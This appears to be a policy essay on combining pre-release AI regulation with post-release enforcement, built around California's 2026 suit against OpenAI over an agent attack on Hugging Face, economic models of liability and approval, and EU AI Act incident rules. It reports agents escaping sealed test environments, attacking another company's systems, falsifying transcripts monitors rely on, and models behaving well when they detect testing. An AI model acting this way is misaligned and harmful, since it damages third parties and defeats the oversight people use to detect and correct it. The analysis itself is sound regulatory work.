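California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face shows how a plaintiff can avoid explaining a model, because the case does not depend on why the agents attacked. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community at large. He alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment though it knew they were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. To prove deception, the state has to compare such facts with OpenAI's public promises about its safeguards, much as the Australian court compared Trivago's advertisements with its prices.

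Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models behave unpredictably and can be destructive. This partly answers a developer who says that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do, since harm can be foreseeable even when its victim is not. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A court could take that as a sign that ordinary care does not prevent such incidents, or that the whole industry takes too little care. Judge Hand reached the second conclusion in 1932 about tugboat owners who had not fitted radios.

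Boone reports that California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, which its law limits to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents would be up to $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company misled as a separate violation.

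The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a large state with legal powers of investigation may have to sue to learn what a developer knows. A case built on broken promises also gives other companies a reason to promise less.

Other states must prove a harder kind of causation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims, and says the state cites the suicide of a 16-year-old who had held long conversations with ChatGPT. Transcripts of what the model wrote cannot show what the boy would have done without it.

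The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, is at an earlier stage. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations. It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order can require a company to withdraw a model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures.

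Four nonprofit groups have asked for a much broader remedy. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to halt further development of the most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they call the models "black boxes" and argue that companies cannot protect the public from systems they do not understand. Their evidence includes the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

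The groups are using enforcement after release to obtain a rule that applies before release. A court that granted the halt would also have to decide what could end it. It would then have to judge whether a new model is safe enough, as an approval authority would, but without the authority's staff. The groups must also show that they themselves lost money or property, which California's unfair competition law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004 but does not require of the attorney general.

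### The case for relying mainly on enforcement

Opacity makes it harder to explain what a model did, but it hinders predicting what a model will do even more, and this is the best reason to rely mainly on enforcement after release. A court has to explain only one event, and it may have a transcript and a model that experts can run again, while an approval authority has to predict the model's behaviour in every situation that may arise.

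Liability does not depend on a release date, so it can also cover what is missed by rules that apply when a model goes on the market, such as internal models, weekly updates and failures to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack under laws that long predate modern AI, when Congress had not passed any of its bills on advanced models. Under liability, developers of harmless models also do not have to wait for permission.

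Regulators also make mistakes. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount when the regulator lacks perfect information, and regulators of opaque models have less information than most. A legislature that accepted this argument could adopt strict liability, require insurance, make developers keep old versions and logs, and let courts multiply damages to make up for undetected cases. For harms that a developer can pay for and victims can trace, this system would probably work better than requiring approval before release.

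### Harms that damages do not reach

Some harms are spread so thinly that nobody sues. If ten million buyers each lose 2 euros, the total is 20 million euros, but no single claim is worth bringing. Class actions and public agencies can deal with this. An order to surrender profits can too, because the court then doesn't need to measure each buyer's loss.

Lawsuits for damages can do little about harm that causes no one a measurable loss. Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that chatbots can weaken public debate by giving each user a version of events that suits them, and that the AI Act neglects this because it concentrates on measurable risks. The objection applies even more strongly to damages, since a claimant needs a loss that a court can put a figure on. Abiri still sees a use for liability, and suggests changing the laws that shield online platforms from claims over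 content so that companies have more reason to limit harmful material.

Money cannot compensate a person who has died. Damages for a death often reflect lost earnings and relatives' losses but leave out much of what life was worth to the person who died. A developer that pays every such judgment in full may therefore spend too little on preventing deaths, especially those of children and retired people, who have little or no income to lose.

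In the most extreme case, an AI catastrophe could leave no court to award damages. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The managers of an AI company would die in such a catastrophe too, which gives them a stronger reason for caution than any fine could. But a manager who expects a rival to build the same model anyway may think that holding back adds little safety, and the threat of a later lawsuit doesn't change that. Enforcement after release can help only if a smaller accident happens first and leads a court or agency to step in.

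## The case for using both

Rules before release depend on predictions that are hard to make for opaque models, and enforcement after release may come too late. Using both could ease each problem, since the rules could prevent harms that can't be left to enforcement, and enforcement could deal with what the rules missed. Competition authorities developed this argument for digital platforms such as search engines and app stores, where their main complaint was that enforcement took too long.

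### The argument about digital platforms

In November 2010, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service in its search results. It fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017. At an OECD meeting in December 2021, the European Consumer Organisation complained that the case had taken 11 years and still did not deal with similar alleged conduct in other markets, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Ex Ante Regulation and Competition* (2022). The EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024.

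Amelia Fletcher, a professor of competition policy, gave the meeting three reasons to add rules set in advance. Cases take so long that a firm can entrench its position and extend it into new markets. Each case is also narrow, which leaves other companies unsure what the law allows and may discourage them from investing. And some causes of the problem, such as users' tendency to join the platform that most other people use, involve no offence to punish.

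Fletcher also saw a tension between acting quickly and finding the right solution, and another between specific rules and flexible principles. A specific rule is quick to enforce but may fit some companies badly. For example, Germany's competition authority experimented with numerical thresholds to decide which platforms its new rules should cover, and found that they included some of the wrong firms and missed some of the right ones.

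Many governments therefore proposed to keep ordinary competition law and add rules for the largest platforms. The EU did this with its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which, for example, bans these platforms from ranking their own products above those of rivals. The platforms must show that they comply, and the European Commission can still bring ordinary competition cases against them.

It is less clear how widely governments agreed. The background paper for the meeting, the OECD's *Ex ante regulation in digital markets* (2021), reports a "broad consensus" that enforcement needed some complement of this kind, and an OECD economics paper, *Competition, regulation, and growth in a digitized world* (2023), refers to "considerable consensus". But the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Ex ante regulation and competition* (2022) states in a footnote that it does not necessarily represent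 the committee's consensus view. It also records that a few countries were still relying on ex post enforcement and felt "no great urge" to add new tools.

Brazil told the meeting that its authority dealt with platforms case by case and could settle disputes relatively quickly. Canada's Competition Policy Council, which the background paper quotes, wanted enforcement to be the first defence and direct regulation the last resort. *A Policymaker’s Guide to Digital Antitrust Regulation* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of such rules, similarly urges governments to consider whether less intrusive and cheaper tools would work.

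Experience since then supports the claim about speed. The first platforms had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from March 2024. The Commission opened investigations of Apple and Meta that month, and in April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. That took 13 months, compared with more than six years for the decision against Google. However, the Act's duties took effect more than three years after the Commission proposed it, and quick fines do not show that the markets have become more competitive.

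### What the OECD has said about AI

The OECD's 2024 report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* makes a more modest case for using both. Its ten policy priorities include clearer liability rules, which apply mainly after harm, as well as "red lines" for AI, investment in safety and adequate risk management, which apply largely before it. The report thus recommends tools of both kinds, but listing them together does not show that each makes up for the other's failures.

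In June 2024, the OECD's competition committee held a hearing on market power in AI, not model safety. One concern was whether a few firms would control the chips and data that AI developers need. According to the OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), the American delegation said that a modest and timely intervention can avoid the need for an extensive one later. A business group replied that it was premature to conclude that existing competition rules were inadequate. Yong Lim, a law professor at Seoul National University, warned that AI markets may easily defy predictions, though he did not want authorities to be passive.

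Austria's delegation called AI a "black box" and wanted systems involved in decisions to be explainable to competition authorities. Singapore's delegation described software, still in development, that companies could use to test their own systems for problems such as algorithmic collusion. A company can run a test like Singapore's on an opaque pricing model, but nobody yet knows how to make a leading language model explainable in the way Austria wanted.

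### From platforms to AI models

The complaint about delay applies even more to AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a case that took as long as the one against Google would end years after people had stopped using the model. The judgment could still compensate victims and set a standard for later models. But it could not prevent the harm, and some of the harms people fear from AI are much harder to reverse than a monopoly.

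Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI models, because nobody can read a model's learned objective the way an official can read a platform's contracts. Much of what platforms do is visible to the businesses that depend on them. If a platform forbids sellers to offer lower prices elsewhere, for example, the ban is written in the contract.

In 2020 Korea's competition authority acted against a platform that favoured its own services in search results, but it told the OECD meeting that the ranking algorithm was still opaque to businesses and consumers. It proposed a law requiring platforms to state in their contracts how they order products. This can work if the platform knows how its algorithm ranks products, but the developer of an opaque AI model may not know the reasons for the model's outputs and so could not disclose them.

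The platform rules also drew on years of enforcement cases, and EU officials told the meeting that this experience had helped to shape the duties in the Digital Markets Act. The OECD background paper adds that the case for rules in advance is particularly strong when authorities have learned a lot from past enforcement and private lawsuits are unlikely. AI does not fit either condition well. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack only in November 2026, so there is no judgment to learn from, and private groups are already suing AI companies.

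Lawmakers can learn from accidents as well as from judgments. Even without a court ruling, the Hugging Face attack showed the need for logs that a model cannot change. But the incidents so far support narrow rules, such as requiring these logs, much better than they support a general standard for what a safe model is.

Finally, "ex ante" has a looser meaning in the debate about platforms. The Digital Markets Act sets out in advance what platforms must and must not do, and the Commission acts when one of them breaks the rules. The Act does not require approval for each new version of a service. A German official at the meeting said a truly ex ante regime might have an institution to scrutinise algorithms and require approval for changes to them, and that this was "not yet on the horizon". The American delegation found the distinction between ex ante and ex post potentially unhelpful, because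 a ban on certain conduct is not regulation in the traditional sense.

The argument about platforms therefore supports clear duties set in advance, such as keeping logs, more than it supports an approval regime like the MONITOR Act's. The case for combining approval with later enforcement depends on what testing a model before release adds when an authority can also withdraw it afterwards.

### A test, withdrawal or both

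Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. A safe model benefits society by €100 million, and a harmful one costs it €1,000 million. A test before release passes 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of harmful ones. If the authority can also withdraw a harmful model after a tenth of the damage is done, the loss from that model falls to €100 million.

| Policy | Calculation | Value in € million |
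|---|---|---|
| Release without checks | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 | −120 |
| Test only | 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 | +12 |
| Withdrawal only | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 | +60 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 | +66 |

In general, let h be the probability that the model is harmful, B the benefit of a safe model and L the loss from a harmful one. If the test passes a share a of safe models and a share b of harmful ones, and a share d of the damage happens before withdrawal, the value of using both is

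(1 − h)aB − hbdL

Using both the test and withdrawal is best here, but the second tool adds much less than the first. The test is worth €132 million to an authority that cannot withdraw models and only €6 million to one that can. If the test cost more than €6 million, including the cost of delay, the authority should rely on withdrawal alone. It should also do so if it could stop the damage after only a twentieth of it had occurred. Withdrawal alone would then be worth €70 million and both together €69 million, because the benefit blocked by the test would exceed the damage it prevented.

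If the harm cannot be undone, d is 1 and withdrawal adds nothing. The authority then chooses between a value of −120 without the test and +12 with it. The same is roughly true when the developer has published the weights and dangerous users have already downloaded them.

Withdrawal itself can also be expensive, for instance because businesses have built their products on the model. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) studied an authority that can either block an activity at the start or allow it, learn its effects and then pay to undo it. They proved that if a firm would go ahead anyway, the authority should block the activity in advance only when its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount. In the example without a test, that amount is €300 million, because withdrawal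 has a 20 per cent probability and its expected cost of €60 million would then cancel the whole gain.

This amount rises when the effects are more uncertain but their average is the same. The authority can undo the worst outcomes and keep the best, so a wider range of possible effects makes it more attractive to allow the activity and learn from it. If release is easy to reverse, uncertainty about an opaque model therefore favours releasing it under supervision over blocking it. But the paper assumes that the true effect becomes public once the activity has begun, which is a strong assumption for an AI model that might conceal what it does.

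Ottaviani and Wickelgren also found that an authority sometimes does better by committing not to review a decision, or by setting a lenient standard for later review. A company may abandon a useful product if it fears that the authority will later make it undo the investment. This approach seems risky for opaque models, because an authority that approves one on little evidence has more reason than usual to review the decision later.

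A company can protect itself from review by making its decision harder to reverse. American and European authorities allowed Facebook to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook then began to integrate the two services, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that this would make a break-up costlier. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020, and a judge ruled against the agency in November 2025. An AI developer could make a model harder to withdraw by quickly building it into hospitals and payment systems, or by publishing its weights.

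### Adding liability

In the example the authority makes both decisions, but a developer also decides how careful to be. Shavell's second paper of 1984 considers how liability and a minimum standard can together influence that decision. The regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets the same standard for all. Liability varies with the danger each firm poses, but it is too weak because firms may avoid being sued or be unable to pay.

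Suppose half of all models are ordinary, with an expected harm of €40 million each, and half are risky, with an expected harm of €160 million each. Developers can buy two safeguards, each of which costs €15 million and halves the remaining harm. An ordinary model should have only the first, which prevents €20 million of harm, because the second would prevent only €10 million. A risky model should have both, because the first prevents €80 million of harm and the second prevents another €40 million.

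If developers expect to pay for half the harm, liability alone leads developers of risky models to buy both safeguards and developers of ordinary models to buy neither. A regulator working alone would require both safeguards for every model, which wastes money on the second safeguard for ordinary models. With liability also in place, the regulator needs to require only the first safeguard, because developers of risky models will buy the second anyway. Safeguards and remaining harm then cost an average of €52.5 million per model, compared with €55 million under either tool alone.

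This illustrates Shavell's result that the standard should be lower when liability supports it than when it stands alone. The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1990 for firms that do not know how much care a court will expect. Some take too little care, hoping the court will accept it, and a minimum standard corrects this. The argument applies to AI because courts are likely to be unpredictable about opaque models, provided the regulator can name a safeguard that works, such as a well-sealed test environment.

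*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) added learning over time. In its model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The company pays for tests before release. After release, evidence arrives free, but a bad product does harm. Everyone sees the evidence and revises the probability that the product is good.

The best policy uses three thresholds. Before release, the company abandons the product if the probability falls below the lowest threshold and releases it once the probability reaches the highest. After release, it withdraws the product if the probability falls below the middle one. An authority might, for example, require 90 per cent confidence to release a model but leave it in use until confidence fell below 60 per cent. These standards are consistent because the authority can wait for more tests before release, while withdrawal permanently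 ends both the benefits and the flow of evidence.

Whether the authority should also use liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If they gain little, the company tends to test doubtful products for too long, because approval is profitable even if the product is bad. Liability reduces that incentive. If other people gain a great deal, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the company may stop testing too soon. The authority should then drop liability altogether and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal.

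Adding a tool can therefore make things worse. An AI developer could use this result to argue that its models benefit society so much that it should be exempt from liability. That argument would require good evidence of those benefits. It would also require Henry and colleagues' other assumptions to hold, including that all test results are public and that the authority can end the harm by ordering withdrawal.

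### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their recommendation on AI regulation since 2023. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a developer that chooses how novel to make an algorithm, where more novelty brings more uncertainty about harm. Requiring approval was not enough by itself, because developers still had an incentive to create algorithms that were too risky. Liability was enough by itself only if developers could pay for all the harm. When they could not, combining liability with a mandatory trial, but not requiring permission to release, came close to the best outcome as long as trials were cheap.

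The trial worked so well partly because the paper assumes that a trial with even a tiny group of users reveals the harm perfectly. A developer therefore knows what damage a full release would do before deciding whether to go ahead with one.

In their May 2026 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allowed developers to be more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe how optimistic they are. Liability then fails even if developers can pay for the harm. Suppose a release would earn €50 million and the regulator expects it to do €100 million of harm. A developer that expects only €10 million of harm will go ahead, even knowing that it must pay for any harm. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

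The new recommendation has two stages. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users, enough to have a good chance of revealing problems but few enough to contain them. It then uses the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to find out what the developer believes. If release is irreversible, there is no second stage, and the regulator can only allow or forbid release on the evidence it already has.

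Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a trial. The release shows that trials of leading models are practical, but Anthropic ran it voluntarily, so it is not evidence that a regulator would choose the right trial size or interpret the results correctly.

The 2026 version addresses a different question from the earlier one, so it does not refute it. The later model starts with an algorithm that the developer has already designed, so it no longer includes the possibility that approval encourages designs that are too risky. It also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so when an overly pessimistic regulator forbids a useful model, it counts this as the right decision. Liability has an advantage here because damages depend on the harm that occurs, not on who predicted it correctly.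 Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and disagree little with them.

Enforcement after release can also weaken a developer's reasons to look for problems beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can investigate its product early only by taking resources away from development. In the model, the regulator can act only once the product is on the market, and can impose fines only if someone has proved harm.

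If the regulator leaves products alone when their harm is unknown, a company that discovers harm gains nothing and is fined. If the regulator instead bans such products, evidence might prevent a ban, but the company still has no reason to look for it if the fine takes all the profit. Figueroa and colleagues prove that whenever fines, bans and investigations lead the regulator to act efficiently after release, the company does no early investigation.

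They therefore suggest accepting some inefficiency later to get more investigation earlier, for instance by capping fines when the expected harm is large. Their model leaves out a direct duty to test, which would be another solution, though a regulator would struggle to check how hard the company had looked.

### When tests and monitoring fail together

The most serious objection to using both is that a model's opacity may make both fail for the same reason. A harmful model that behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being watched might pass the test before release and then avoid detection in use. The economic models above leave out this possibility. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that use reveals the effects, and Henry and colleagues assume that evidence points in the right direction on average, both before and after release. The 2026 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues allows for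 some uncertainty after a trial, but not for a product that systematically behaves better during the trial.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose monitoring misses 30 per cent of harmful models, which then do all their damage, while the authority still stops the others after a tenth of theirs. If tests and monitoring fail independently, 9 per cent of harmful models get past both, but if they fail on exactly the same models, 30 per cent do. The table gives the results in millions of euros for two sizes of harm.

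| Policy | A harmful model costs 1,000 | A harmful model costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | +12 | −18 |
| Monitoring and withdrawal only | +6 | −31 |
| Both, failing independently | +50 | +39 |
| Both, failing on the same models | +12 | −18 |

With the larger harm, neither the test nor monitoring justifies release on its own, but the two together do if they fail independently. If they fail on the same models, monitoring adds nothing to the test, and an authority that wrongly assumed independence would allow a release with an expected loss of €18 million.

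Some evidence suggests that the failures overlap. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and some change their behaviour when they do. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise that a monitor will read its output. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack show that agents can interfere with the records that monitors rely on.

Complete overlap is unlikely, however, because the two checks do not have to use the same evidence. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, but users noticed it quickly. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the attackers' actions from its own logs, regardless of what the agents had written in theirs. Harm often leaves traces outside the model, such as a drained bank account or a rise in hospital admissions, and these remain visible even if the model can recognise a test.

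Testing before release and monitoring after it probably overlap most for harms that leave no evidence beyond the model's own replies. If a furniture shop's model deceives buyers about why it recommends a sofa, the tester and the monitor both see only a plausible reply, and buyers don't know they have reason to complain. Warehouse records, by contrast, will expose a false statement about stock both in testing and in use. A regulator should therefore ask what evidence each check uses before counting them as two independent checks.

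The regulator can also try to measure how often both checks miss the same faults. Suppose researchers train 100 models with known faults, and 30 of them pass the test before release. The regulator can then run those 30 under its monitoring system, which, say, catches 70 per cent of all the faulty models. If it catches none of the 30, the two checks miss the same faults. If it catches about 21, they fail more or less independently. This experiment is limited because accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, as they were for the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

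If the checks overlap, a third method of reading the model's replies will probably add little. The regulator would do better to require a safeguard that does not depend on recognising bad behaviour, such as the refund limit or a network that gives an agent no route to other companies' systems. This safeguard has to be in place before release, and somebody has to check afterwards that it still works, since agents have escaped from test environments that their developers believed were sealed.

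## How the two can be coordinated

Coordinating rules before release with enforcement after it involves four tasks. First, regulators must use evidence from incidents to revise the advance rules. For example, a regulator that requires sealed test environments, and later learns that agents escaped from one, has to be able to tighten the requirement. Second, the files a developer prepares before release must be usable in a later investigation. Third, authorities should avoid punishing the same act twice. Fourth, the law must specify whether meeting the advance rules protects a company from liability if its model does harm.

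### Passing evidence between the two stages

An incident can lead to new rules only if the people who write them learn about it. A legislature can amend its statute after each incident, but that may take years. Letting an agency update the list of required tests and safeguards is quicker, and so is requiring the model to be re-examined automatically after a serious incident.

Enforcers also need information from before release. Suppose the shop's customer-service model passed its tests in March and deceives a buyer in June. To find the cause, an investigator needs the March version of the model, the test transcripts and any warnings from the testers. A certificate showing that the model passed is of little use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not say what investigation must follow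 or what evidence developers must keep.

Keeping every record, though, gives engineers a reason not to write down worries that may turn up in a lawsuit. American aviation law offers a compromise. Lawyers in a damages case cannot use the accident board's report, which gives its view of the probable cause, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

### Overlapping duties and double penalties

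If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and copies personal data, the agent's developer may have violated an AI law, a data protection law and a consumer protection law. The combined fines may be too much, though compensating the victims is not a second punishment. Suppose the harm is €10 million and authorities catch half of such cases. The developer should then pay €20 million in total for each case caught, including damages. If two authorities each demand that much, the developer will pay on average twice the harm it causes, and may keep a useful model off the market or try harder to hide its incidents.

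In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that two authorities may pursue a company over the same facts under laws with different aims. In that case, Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over a system of discounts, and the competition authority had fined it €37.4 million in 2012 over the same discounts. This is allowed only if companies can foresee it, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty fits the seriousness of the offence. Under the AI Act, national authorities must also take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

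Duties can overlap, just as fines can. The OECD's *Competition policy in digital markets* compares recent competition cases in the G7 countries with their new advance rules, to see where they complement each other and where they overlap. Britain planned for one such overlap in November 2023, when its competition authority accepted commitments from Amazon and Meta about how they use data from other businesses, such as the independent sellers on Amazon's site. The commitments lapse if obligations under new advance rules cover the same concerns, so neither company has to follow duplicate requirements.

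### Compliance as a shield

American courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum, so a company that met it can still lose a negligence case if a careful company would have done more. Medical devices are a partial exception, and the Supreme Court's reasons are useful for AI. In 1996 the Court allowed patients to sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only as equivalent to an older product. In 2008 it barred most claims about the design of devices that had gone through full approval. The FDA spent about 20 hours on a typical equivalence review and about 1,200 hours on a full one, so manufacturers got more protection from lawsuits when the agency had checked their devices more thoroughly.

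People who favour a shield argue that an expert agency weighs a product's benefits to all its users, while a jury mostly sees one injured person. If juries can overrule the agency, companies may withhold products that the agency rightly thought worth having. A shield also rewards companies for submitting to inspection, which matters when inspection is voluntary. An early draft of California's SB 813, a bill on private certifiers of AI, would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits.

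The objection is that a shield removes a developer's reason to act on information only it has. In the earlier example, the regulator required one safeguard, and the threat of liability led developers of risky models to buy a second. If the first safeguard protects them from all claims, they will not buy the second. A risky model then costs society €95 million instead of €70 million, and the average cost per model rises from €52.5 million to €65 million. Requiring both safeguards for every model would lower the average only to €55 million, because the second safeguard costs more than it saves on ordinary models.

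A shield from lawsuits also leaves victims without compensation when the agency makes a mistake. From 1996, Michigan protected drug companies from most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. Michigan patients harmed by the painkiller Vioxx generally could not sue Merck, although patients in other states could. The state repealed the law in 2023.

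For opaque models the objection seems stronger, because a passed test shows little about what a model will do in other situations. A court could treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. Fuller protection from liability makes sense where the authority verified the very thing the victim complains about, such as a refund limit in the payment software, and the developer withheld nothing. The EU's Product Liability Directive is narrower still. It excuses a manufacturer when legal requirements themselves caused the defect, but not merely because the product met them.

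Protecting a company that reports an incident is different from protecting one that followed the rules. Without protection, a developer that looks for problems and finds one may only get a fine for it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where people who report a safety problem can escape sanctions. If the safe harbour covered fines but not damages, the regulator would learn about the incident and victims could still claim compensation.

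### One agency or two

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) examines whether the same body should inspect a company before an accident and investigate it afterwards. An agency that approved a model may be reluctant to find, after an accident, that it should have refused. Officials may also grow too close to the companies they supervise, which economists call capture.

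In one model, a company chooses whether to take care, which costs money but makes an accident less likely. It earns a reward if no accident happens, but loses the reward if an inspector reports that it was careless. The reward may be money, or a good reputation and lighter regulation. The company cannot pay for the damage an accident causes, but it has hidden money for bribes. To keep inspectors honest, the government must pay them at least as much for reporting carelessness as the company would offer for silence.

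A bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the company, and large bribes lose a greater share of their value because they are harder to hide. Suppose a careless company would gain €400,000 on average from an inspector's silence, but a bribe of that size is worth only €270,000 to the inspector. With a single agency, the company can pay the same bribe whatever happens later, so a reward of €270,000 for an honest report is just enough to prevent the bribe.

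With two agencies, an investigator from the second may uncover both the carelessness and the bribe after an accident. If the chance of this is 20 per cent, the company will arrange to pay only in the other 80 per cent of cases, which lets it offer €500,000 for the same average cost. But a bribe of €500,000 is worth only €300,000 to the inspector, or €240,000 on average, so the government can keep the inspector honest for €30,000 less than with a single agency. If every bribe lost the same share of its value, splitting the agency would make no difference.

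The model also explains why investigations after an accident may be worth paying for. By then the company has lost its reward and has nothing left to take, so a single agency gains nothing by investigating. A separate investigator is useful because the prospect of an investigation makes the first inspector harder to bribe. Hiriart and colleagues show that inspections before and after an accident can then reinforce each other, especially when inspections seldom reveal how careful the company was, a weakness that inspections of large language models largely share.

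Governments have both separated and combined the roles of setting safety rules and overseeing safety. Canada's Department of Transport once set airline safety standards, licensed airlines and investigated their accidents. The government created a separate accident board because of concern about the department's independence. The US Department of Energy merged the office that wrote safety guidance for its nuclear sites with the office that oversaw their safety. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

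However, a second agency costs money to set up, and the model predicts more inspections, which would require larger budgets. The model also assumes that both agencies can learn how careful the company was. With an opaque AI model, the second agency may be unable to learn this without the first agency's files and staff. Few people can judge the audit of a leading AI model, and the two agencies would compete for them with each other and with the AI companies.

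Australia's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, makes a related case for keeping expertise together. Its submission in the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) describes how the same conduct can distort consumers' choices and entrench a company's market power. An agency with both mandates can examine both effects in a single review.

Britain has kept its agencies separate but coordinates them through a forum of digital regulators, which includes the authorities for competition, financial services, data protection and telecommunications. According to the OECD, Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands have created similar bodies. These forums connect agencies that cover different subjects rather than different stages of a product's life, but they could use the same approach to handle files from before and after release.

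Korea shows the risk of not settling regulators' boundaries first. In 2020 and 2021, its competition authority and its communications regulator backed rival bills on online platforms, with overlapping duties. The country's telecommunications law gives companies some protection, because the competition authority may not penalise an act on the same grounds once the communications regulator has done so.

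For AI, it seems best to let investigators at a separate agency read everything the approving agency read and question its staff, but to give the approving agency no say in their conclusions. This keeps most of the protection against regulatory capture without forcing the investigators to start from nothing.

### Three regimes

The EU, several American states and the FDA already combine checks before release with duties after it.

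| Regime | What somebody checks before release | Who checks | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Data, documents and risk management | Usually the provider itself | A substantial change to the system |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer's safety report | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | A material change to the model |
| California | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own methods | The developer, with no routine outside check | A new or modified model |
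| US medical devices | Usually, equivalence to a device already on sale | The FDA | A significant change outside an agreed plan |

### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so a provider has to decide what it will monitor before it sells the system. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. It must also keep its documentation for ten years.

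This is a sensible way to pass evidence from one stage to the other, but nobody has tried it yet. The monitoring and reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Once the reports arrive, the European Commission can use them to revise the advance rules, since it has the power to add uses to the high-risk list.

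Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI explains that this duty depends on a definition written for AI systems with a particular purpose, and that lawmakers did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models to the Act. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face plausibly fits only the part about property, but that part seems to cover only physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

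The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording. Neither document binds the courts. The Act also applies only to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an internal one. LawAI argues that the Act still covered the attack because it involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

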